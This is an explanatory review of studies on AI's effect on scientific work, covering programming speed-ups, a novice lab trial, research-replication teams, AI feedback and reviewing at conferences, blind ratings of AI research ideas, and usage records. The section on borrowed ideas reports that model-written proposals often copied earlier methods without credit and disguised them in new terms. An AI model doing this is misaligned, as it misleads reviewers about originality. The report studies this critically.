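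METR concludes that the true gain was probably larger than it measured. That follows if people hold back the jobs on which AI would have saved the most time, but the first experiment showed that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI helped. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated that AI cut working time by 6% overall, but by 12% on jobs that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. Their expectations were therefore informative this time, though still too high. The estimated saving was 25% for the programmer who gained the most, but the best result out of 57 probably owes something to luck.

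The difficulty will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do will be the ones who gain the least from it. METR is therefore considering shorter and better-paid experiments, experiments in which everyone does the same task, and experiments that assign AI to people instead of to jobs, so that each person works either with AI on everything or without it on everything. Nobody would then hold back particular jobs, but even fewer people would agree to take part.

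### Speed-ups in AI research

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026, avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

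This task is closer to research than fixing bugs is, since a machine learning researcher might spend a day on it. Everyone also works on the same problem, so nobody can keep the interesting ones out of the experiment. But it is a single task, and it is unusually easy to score because anyone can time the script. The result shows how much a newer model improves on an older one, not how much AI helps compared with no AI, though the first comparison is more practical for people who already use AI every day.

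For a whole company, nobody can toss a coin. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the gain indirectly from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce M times as much code, a standard economic model puts the overall gain at:

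U = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, U is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps with nothing except code.

If coding is half the work, the bottleneck rule allows at most a twofold gain, but only while the mix of work stays the same. With a fixed mix, code output could also have at most doubled, but it grew eightfold. So researchers must have changed how they work, by running analyses or building tools they would once have skipped. In Kwa's model, more code still adds to research even when the other half of the work doesn't speed up, but each extra line adds less than the one before.

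Kwa lists reasons why the true gain may be smaller. In the first METR experiment, ten of the programmers finished comparable jobs with and without AI, and their code was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long with AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, M falls to about 4.4 and the gain to about 2.1. Staff may also produce a lot of code that hardly matters. At METR, for example, people have had AI diagram all the dependencies between tasks in a project, which nobody would have done by hand. Kwa's best guess is still about 2.5, though some colleagues disagree.

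For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that the team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. The team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

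It's hard to know how much weight to give this. The team had far better access than most outsiders, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative before publication. Anthropic's computing power and staff also changed during the period. The team is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but the 80% figure is a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, which a randomised experiment would have measured.

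All three estimates put the gain at roughly a factor of two, but they measure different things, so they do not confirm one another. The pilot compares two models on one task, Kwa estimates how much more each researcher gets done, and the assessment concerns the progress of a whole company, which also depends on its computers. Given all three, a return to the slowdown of early 2025 is very unlikely for people who build AI. They are weaker evidence about historians or nurses, who do much less of their work in code.

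### Novices in a laboratory

An AI agent can do some of a programmer's work because all of that work is on a computer, but a chatbot can only advise someone working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a chatbot's advice helps people with almost no laboratory experience do basic laboratory work.

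The experiment ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and half studied subjects related to biology. They were randomly assigned to a group of 76 that could use the internet, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but no chatbots, or a group of 77 that had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They worked alone, were given only a goal for each task, and chose their own materials. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

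The main measure was how many people completed a workflow of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to show that either group did better.

The AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group completed, against 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also completed it about six days sooner.

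Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. But it fits the step-by-step results, and the two results together make a modest benefit more likely than none.

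Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Unlike the participants with AI, the programmers still believed after dozens of hours with it that it was speeding them up. A likely reason is that failure in a laboratory is hard to overlook, whereas a programmer who eventually finishes a task gets no sign that it could have gone faster.

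### How strong benchmark scores and a null result can both be true

By the time of the laboratory trial, leading models scored higher than experts on written biology tests, including tests of how to plan experiments and what to do when they go wrong. The tests and the trial measured different things, so the trial's null result doesn't contradict those scores, though someone who trusted the scores would have expected the AI group to win easily.

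Part of the explanation is statistical. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the whole workflow, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. The margin of error for the relative chance of finishing runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would still have missed the effect more than half the time. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

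Completing the workflow also requires success at every stage, so the chance of completing it is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. If AI makes people 1.25 times as likely to succeed at one stage and does nothing for the others, the share who finish rises from 6.6% to 8.3%, which is about one more person in a group of 77. This is the bottleneck rule applied to chances of success instead of hours. More than half of each group completed the task with the largest gap, while almost nobody completed the workflow, so the bottleneck must have been elsewhere.

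A benchmark also supplies the question, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded photographs, but those who used AI more were not noticeably more likely to succeed at the one task on which Hong and colleagues could test this. For some tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered their materials sooner than the internet group, but got the order right no more often. An expert would have caught many of these mistakes, but a novice can't tell whether such advice is good, even after following it.

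The trial also compared people using AI with people who had the whole internet and eight weeks to use it, whereas a benchmark compares a model with an expert who answers without help. A video of someone doing the job properly may teach a beginner more about handling equipment than the best written answer, so AI had less to add than the benchmark scores suggest.

The same gap appears in work done entirely on a computer. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who run the projects would reject about half of the code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, even though the changes passed its automatic tests. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six leading models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two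 models at the top of its own index of AI capabilities.

The models could still be useful to Epoch's employees. A draft that isn't good enough to publish can save its reader a day if she can see what is wrong with it. The benchmark scores don't measure how long she takes to find the problems, which depends on her as much as on the model.

The models in the laboratory trial are about a year and a half old, and models have since become much better at reading photographs and working through long procedures. Participants today would also have more practice with chatbots. So the 5.2% is weak evidence of what novices could do with AI now. The reasons benchmarks overstate the help also apply to newer models, but less strongly as models learn to ask for missing information and correct badly put questions.

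### Teams that check published research

Programming for an established project and basic laboratory work involve little judgment about whether a finding is right. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgment in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which checked the results of published social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some had it do the checking with only minimal guidance.

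The teams had to reproduce each paper's numbers, look for errors in the analysis, and propose and run robustness checks. A robustness check repeats an analysis with a different but equally reasonable choice, such as another way of handling missing answers, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

Teams without AI and teams with an AI assistant reproduced the numbers equally often, and both did far better than AI-led teams. Both also did better than AI-led teams on robustness checks. Teams without AI found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams, which found an average of 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams.

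The final version, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026 and has the same main result. AI assistance did no harm on most measures but gave no measurable advantage, and AI-assisted teams detected fewer major errors than human-only teams.

The last of these findings matters most for the value of research help. The AI-assisted teams did as well as the others at reproducing published numbers, and anyone can see whether a number matches. But a missed error isn't visible, so a team that checked only whether its numbers matched would have concluded that AI had done no harm. In the formula for net benefit, the AI-assisted teams had a higher e, the chance that an error gets past the check.

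Messeri and Crockett's illusions of understanding would predict something like this, since people who get a fluent explanation of a paper's code may feel that they have read it. The teams may also have spent time prompting that they could have spent reading, and had less attention left for the paper because they were learning the tool as they worked. The result fits both explanations. It matters which is right, because practice would fix the second problem but might make the first one worse.

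The AI-led teams reproduced the numbers 37% of the time, which could still be useful because most published papers are never checked. The 2026 paper suggests using AI where human review would cost too much. If a journal had 500 old papers that nobody would check by hand, AI with the same success rate would reproduce about 185 of them, and staff could skip those and decide which of the other 315 deserve a person's time. They would learn very little from a failure, because the human teams reproduced far more papers than the AI did, so most of its failures came from its own mistakes, not problems in the papers. A success wouldn't show that the analysis is sound, and the AI-led teams were the worst at checking that.

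Brodeur and colleagues first published these results in January 2025, so the teams used general-purpose chatbots from 2024 or earlier, which could not rerun a whole analysis on their own as coding agents now do. With current agents, the 37% would almost certainly be much higher, because they have improved most at well-defined, checkable tasks such as rerunning code until the numbers match.

It's less clear that the AI-assisted teams would now find as many errors as people working alone. A better agent would spot more errors itself, but its users would also have more reason to trust it and less reason to read the code. Anthropic's experiment with social scientists can't settle this because it counted projects rather than errors. Researchers could settle it by planting errors in a set of papers and repeating the three-way comparison with today's agents, scoring each team on the errors it missed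 and the numbers it matched.

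## Randomised and blind tests of AI feedback and AI research ideas

People also ask AI for advice, such as what is wrong with a draft or what to study next, and then do the work themselves. Advice is harder to test than work the AI does itself, because people can ignore it and a finished paper doesn't show which parts came from it. Researchers have randomly given AI advice to some people and not others to see whether it changes what they do, and have asked experts to rate AI and human work without telling them which was which.

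### Feedback by email on preprints

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, sent researchers model-written feedback on their preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They collected 34,340 papers that appeared on the preprint site arXiv between January and June 2024, and randomly chose about half of those in each of 150 fields to get feedback. They then dropped 3,320 papers that had been replaced with a new version before the feedback was ready, since the feedback couldn't have caused those revisions. That left 31,020 papers by 45,466 authors, and 15,542 of the papers got feedback.

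In June or August 2024, those papers' authors received an email with a private link to comments on their paper, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check. The other authors received no email. Wang and colleagues then counted the new versions that authors posted within a month.

Papers with feedback averaged 0.044 new versions each, compared with 0.039 for the rest, a relative rise of 12.55%. This is one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 78 in total. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

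The effect was probably larger among people who read the feedback, because the average includes everyone who got the email, and many presumably never opened it. If a third of the authors read the comments, and the comments affected only them, the effect on their papers would be three times as large, or about one extra revision for every 67 papers.

The gains were concentrated among authors who probably find it harder to get comments from colleagues. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, and hardly at all for other papers. They rose by 18.9% among early-career researchers, by 20.2% among those with a lower h-index (a measure based on how often their papers are cited), and by 26.4% for papers with short reference lists. The effects for senior and much-cited researchers were smaller and could be due to chance, but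 this doesn't establish that the feedback helped them less, because estimates for only part of the sample are less precise.

Authors may post a new version to fix a typo, add a missing coauthor or follow bad advice, so counting revisions doesn't show whether papers improved. Wang and colleagues used software to compare the old and new versions, and found little difference in surface edits between the two groups. Authors with feedback seemed to make more substantive changes, but the evidence is only suggestive. A stronger test would have experts compare each paper's two versions without knowing which was newer or whether the author had received feedback.

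The email itself may also have prompted some revisions, by reminding people of a paper they had meant to fix. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought people would dismiss it as spam. They argue that authors did engage with the comments, and part of their evidence is that recipients used AI more in later papers. Among authors whose earlier writing had shown little sign of AI, a detection program estimated the share of AI text in abstracts over the next year at 15.0% for those who received feedback and 14.2% for those who didn't. But an email advertising what AI can do might have increased AI use even among people who learned nothing from the comments. The increase also doesn't show that the later papers were better.

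Authors may do more with comments that arrive before a deadline. In January 2026, Google gave feedback on about 4,500 papers that authors were about to submit to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 31% of survey respondents with experimental papers ran new experiments because of the feedback. Among those with theoretical papers, 35.4% said the feedback had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

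Only 869 people answered the survey, so at most about 270 reported new experiments. That is 6% of the papers if nobody else ran any. There was also no control group, and authors often run extra experiments just before a deadline anyway. Still, the replies suggest much deeper changes than one extra revision for every 200 papers. The tool was newer, and authors had asked for its help while there was still time to act on it.

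### Advice for peer reviewers

Authors at AI conferences complain of reviews that dismiss a paper in a few vague words. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build a system that advises reviewers on how to improve their reviews, and tested it at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The system commented on vague criticism, rudeness and questions that the paper already answered, but didn't suggest new criticisms. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, the system flagged that the paper had results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead.

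Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, which only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Reviews selected for feedback, including those nobody changed, grew by 21 words on average, compared with 7 in the control group.

Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is better evidence of improvement than a count of revisions, but all 100 came from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the suggestions. The result therefore shows that following the advice improves a review, but not how much the average review improved. About three quarters of the reviewers who got feedback changed nothing.

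In a follow-up study of these reviewers, *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), many intended to revise their reviews but didn't always do so. Those who did mostly added detail or clarified their points. The advice often seemed too generic to reviewers who made no changes.

Authors wrote 6% longer replies when a reviewer had been selected for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one such reviewer and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of review quality, though, because better reviews could get some strong papers accepted and as many weak ones rejected.

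In 2026, ICML tested something closer to ordinary practice by randomising its rules on AI use in peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two policies. One banned language models in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban.

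The rules made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rules) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). Reviews under the looser rules were 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversee reviewers rated them slightly higher. About half of the gap in ratings disappeared once Kim and colleagues accounted for length. In an earlier experiment at another conference, people gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. A second comparison at ICML, between reviews of the same paper under different rules, found no difference in quality.

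Part of the reason may be that many reviewers broke the rules. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned the rules to individual reviewers, and a program that detects AI text classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4% under the looser rules. If the program is accurate, the ban changed whether a review was human-written in only about one case in eight. The margin of error on the average score is about 0.07 points, so AI could have moved the score in each of those reviews by up to half a point without the trial detecting it.

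Reviewers reported a wider gap in an anonymous survey, where 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the looser rules. Based on those figures, AI could have moved a score by only about 0.1. So permission to use AI for reading and polishing had little effect on decisions, but the trial provides little evidence about AI that judges the papers.

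### Reviews that AI writes

In autumn 2025, the AAAI conference, another large meeting on AI, added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than a dollar per paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. Of those who rated the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not.

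On average, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap on finding technical errors. They also thought AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and fussed more over minor problems. Only 13.8% of reviewers and organisers said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

The survey was neither randomised nor blind. People chose whether to answer, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews by a wider margin than reviewers and organisers did. This may be because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations for authors to resent.

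Blind comparisons avoid some of these problems. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged to be unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' preference deserves more weight because an AI judge may favour writing like its own.

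King and Worthington cite two other comparisons, which had conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies judged reviews in different ways, so both results could be right.

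An editor's preference shows that a review is clear and seems thorough, but not that its criticisms are correct. Researchers can also plant an error in a paper and check whether reviews find it. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find some of the flaws. Unlike a preference vote, this method can show that a polished review missed something. However, it tests only part of reviewing, and planted errors may be easier to find than authors' own mistakes.

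*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes Agents4Science, a conference for papers whose main authors are AI agents. Three AI reviewers scored 253 submissions, and the 79 that averaged at least 4 out of 6 went to human experts. The experts accepted 48 of these, about three in five, without seeing the AI reviews. To find out how many good papers the AI reviewers had rejected, the organisers would have needed to send the experts some of the other 174.

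The NeurIPS conference designed a more direct experiment for its 2026 reviews. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, chat freely with a language model, or use one with more structured guidance. Senior researchers then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The experiment compares kinds of help rather than policies that reviewers may ignore. The organisers also log every exchange with the model.

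### Research ideas under blind review

In an influential early test, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to propose one project each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects on the same topics. For each topic, it read related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs.

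All the proposals followed one template, and a model rewrote them in a common style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the source from the writing. Then 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could be due to chance.

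The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the system's highest-ranked ideas, out of thousands, with fairly typical ideas from people. That comparison is reasonable for someone deciding whether to ask AI for suggestions over an afternoon, but poor for judging whether AI has better ideas than scientists do at their best.

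Blind rating prevents reviewers from favouring or marking down an idea because a machine wrote it. It shows how good an idea looks to experts, which matters because funders and supervisors have to choose between proposals before anyone has tried them. But experts' impressions are unreliable. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and compared their rankings, the groups agreed on whether an idea was among the best or the worst only 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for submissions to ICLR, whose reviewers could see results. Overall scores also correlated strongly with novelty (0.725) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.097), so reviewers gave little weight to whether anyone could carry out the project.

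### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each a human or an AI idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours each on average. They could change details but not the main method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a human or an AI.

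The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| Criterion | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on every criterion as proposals, but lower on every criterion as finished projects. With only 43 projects, chance could explain the final gap. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' ratings fell more than the human ideas' did. Someone choosing a project by the blind ratings of the proposals would have favoured the AI ideas, and would have spent about a hundred hours on one before seeing the result.

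The reviewers' comments suggest why. When scoring proposals, they often assumed the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. Some AI ideas also couldn't be completed in three months. One included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate a model's answers, and a reviewer had called that study a major attraction. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the people with a model judge, which a later reviewer criticised. Six AI ideas lost a human study in this way, but leaving them out didn't change the main result.

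The researchers spent more time on the human ideas, an average of 113 hours against 94, which may have helped those projects a little. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the result may not hold in chemistry or history. The ideas also came from a mid-2024 model, and today's models are far stronger and can run many such experiments themselves. If a trial takes a few dollars of computing instead of a hundred hours of someone's time, a list of mostly wrong ideas becomes much more useful.

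Reviewers still scored the finished projects, and they can be wrong even after seeing the results. It may take years of other people's work to find out whether an idea leads to anything useful.

### Borrowed ideas and the problem of novelty

A more basic problem with the high novelty scores is that some of the ideas weren't new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 model-written research proposals and papers were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with code released by Si and colleagues. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to demonstrate their systems.

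The experts found that 18 of the 50 copied a method from earlier work or took a large part of it from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose work appeared to have been used, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50. Some couldn't be reached, so the true figure may be higher.

Two of the confirmed cases were among the four sample proposals that Si and colleagues published in 2024. One of them, on measuring how uncertain a language model is, matched a 2023 paper step by step but with different terms. For instance, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the original study hadn't noticed the match. They were scoring novelty and feasibility, and nobody had asked them to look for a source.

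Software did little better at detecting copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers, then tested whether models could detect the copying. Given both the copy and the original, models recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to search for the original themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell to 51.3% and GPT-4o's to 68.5%. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies it was given. The main difficulty was finding the right paper, and search is one of the areas where AI systems have improved most since then.

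Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask experts to search human proposals with the same suspicion, so the 24% has no human baseline, and people also reinvent and borrow methods. Telling experts to expect plagiarism also encourages them to see it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points out of five. The study therefore shows that model-written proposals often contain disguised borrowing, but not that they contain more of it than human proposals do.

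It also shows why novelty is the hardest quality to score. A reviewer can show that an idea is old by finding the original paper, but can't confirm that it is new without knowing the whole literature. A model makes the search harder when it describes an old method in new words, because a reviewer who looks up "resonance graph" won't find a paper about adjacency matrices. Feasibility is easier to settle, because someone can try the project.

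Novelty also depends on how many other people have the same idea. Si and colleagues' system wrote 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of model-written proposals were more alike than those of human papers on the same topics. If a hundred laboratories ask the same model what to study, many may get the same suggestion. A reviewer who sees only one of those proposals might reasonably score it as new, so rating proposals individually would miss the duplication.

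## How scientists use AI: usage records and surveys

In an experiment, the organisers decide what kind of help people get. Outside experiments, scientists ask for whatever they think will be useful, and AI companies can count the requests. In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use AI, combining usage records with a survey. Google worked with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

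| | Google and MIT | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Records | Scientific requests among about 15 million Gemini interactions | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 207,049 research sessions |
| People surveyed | Over 600 | 251 | 528 |
| Main uses | Analysis, coding, preparing manuscripts | Reading (28%), writing (27%) | Data analysis, writing |
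| Speed | Respondents think AI saves them nearly 7 hours a week | Respondents think the same work would take about 1.9 times as long without AI | A model of possible gains, with about twice the output in computing and statistics |

### Finding the scientists

Most chatbot users don't tell the company what they do for a living, so Google had to guess from what they typed. Codreanu and colleagues applied three filters to the sample from Google's ATLAS study. The first removed education and anything that wasn't work. The second kept only the occupations that do most research. Many people in those occupations aren't scientists, so the third kept only interactions that met the OECD's definition of research. Over 86% of ATLAS conversations took place outside work, so only about two million of the 15 million interactions could have passed the first filter.

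The filters probably miss some kinds of requests from scientists more often than others. A question about soil bacteria reveals that the user is a scientist, but a request to fix the commas in a cover letter may not. Google's figures may therefore understate how much routine writing help scientists get.

For OpenAI's report, Liao and colleagues studied people already known to be scientists, members of a plan that gives academic researchers free access to ChatGPT. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, explains that the messages came from both ChatGPT and Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI's general usage figures leave out. The scientists worked in biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics and physics, so the study does not cover historians or economists.

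Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the web version of *AI for scientific discovery*, covers 128,914 sessions with Claude's general tools for chat and office work and 78,135 with Claude Code, its coding agent. The sessions came from people on personal plans between 2 August and 30 September 2026. A model first classified each session as research work or not, then labelled it with one field, one subfield and one task from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that a co-author of the report helped build. Anthropic kept only these labels, not the researchers' data or hypotheses.

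*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* describes how Anthropic tested the model that sorted the sessions by field, subfield and task. The company generated 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, and the model chose the right field for 83% of them, the right subfield for 74% and the right task for 69%. Half of the transcripts contained the wording of the label, which made the test easier. On the other half, the model chose the right task for 64%. Real sessions are probably even harder to sort, because people wander off the subject.

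With thousands of tasks to choose from, 69% isn't bad. Many errors presumably fall on a neighbouring task, and these no longer matter when Anthropic groups the tasks into eight broad steps. Anthropic also repeated its analysis on the 60–62% of sessions that the model had labelled with most confidence, and the correlations it reports changed by 0.04 or less. This gives some reassurance about the broad comparisons, though it wouldn't reveal errors the model made with high confidence. There is less reassurance for OpenAI's data. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Nature* news story, relays the complaint that nobody could check the sorting by hand because the team did not read the messages, to protect the scientists' privacy.

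### Requests compared with working time

Anthropic compared the share of sessions on each step of research with the share of research time that scientists spend on that step. The last row of the table is the remainder after the four steps above it.

| Step | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
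| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 20.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

Writing makes up twice as large a share of scientists' Claude use as of their working time, and gathering data makes up less than half as large a share. Much of the data-gathering gap exists because a chatbot can't do physical work such as taking blood samples or running a gel. It can collect data from websites, and purely digital gathering may make up a larger share of Claude use than of working time. Anthropic also had a model rate how well AI could in principle do each task. Tasks in the top fifth of those ratings took up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of working time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used either product for tasks in the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical work.

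These comparisons need care because they count sessions regardless of length. A chemist who has Claude shorten an abstract and a chemist who spends an afternoon with it on a reaction model each add one session. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a surge in writing requests would lower the share for data gathering even if scientists gathered as much data with Claude as before.

The Claude Code column mostly reflects people who write code for a living. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of those sessions, and researchers in artificial intelligence and machine learning are 1.2% but accounted for 15.2%. Sessions in the general Claude products were spread more evenly, with 11.9% in computer science, 8.4% in engineering and 7.7% in medicine, but medicine and laboratory chemistry were still underrepresented relative to their numbers of researchers.

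OpenAI's ranking is different, with reading and learning first. In an earlier report from January 2026, analysis came last. OpenAI (2026) counted about 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics from 1.3 million people, or six or seven each. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reports that most of the scientists and engineers among them used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculation.

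Part of the disagreement comes from how each company counted. OpenAI calculated the mix of messages for each scientist and then averaged across scientists, while Anthropic pooled all the sessions. Suppose one researcher makes 90 requests, all about analysis, and another makes 10, all about reading. Analysis makes up 90% of the requests when they are pooled, but its average share across the two people is 50%. If heavy users of AI do a lot of analysis, as seems likely, Anthropic's method will rank analysis higher than OpenAI's even when scientists use the two companies' products in the same way. They may also use the products differently, since people who mostly want help with code may prefer Claude.

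### Where the ideas come from

In OpenAI's study, 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, while 4.2% of Claude sessions were for this purpose. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of scientists and the second is a share of sessions. 智东西 explains that OpenAI counted anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study, and the average scientist in the sample sent about 320 messages in all. A scientist who sent that many could therefore be counted in the 68% with about 1% of their messages devoted to ideas.

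Anthropic's method probably misses some use of AI for ideas. Each session gets one label, so if a geneticist asks which of two hypotheses looks more promising and then spends an hour testing that one with Claude, the whole session counts as analysis. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the low figure and, according to EconoTimes, also suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or think AI isn't good at it. In Claude Science, the company's product for researchers, ideas made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than ideas' share of research time.

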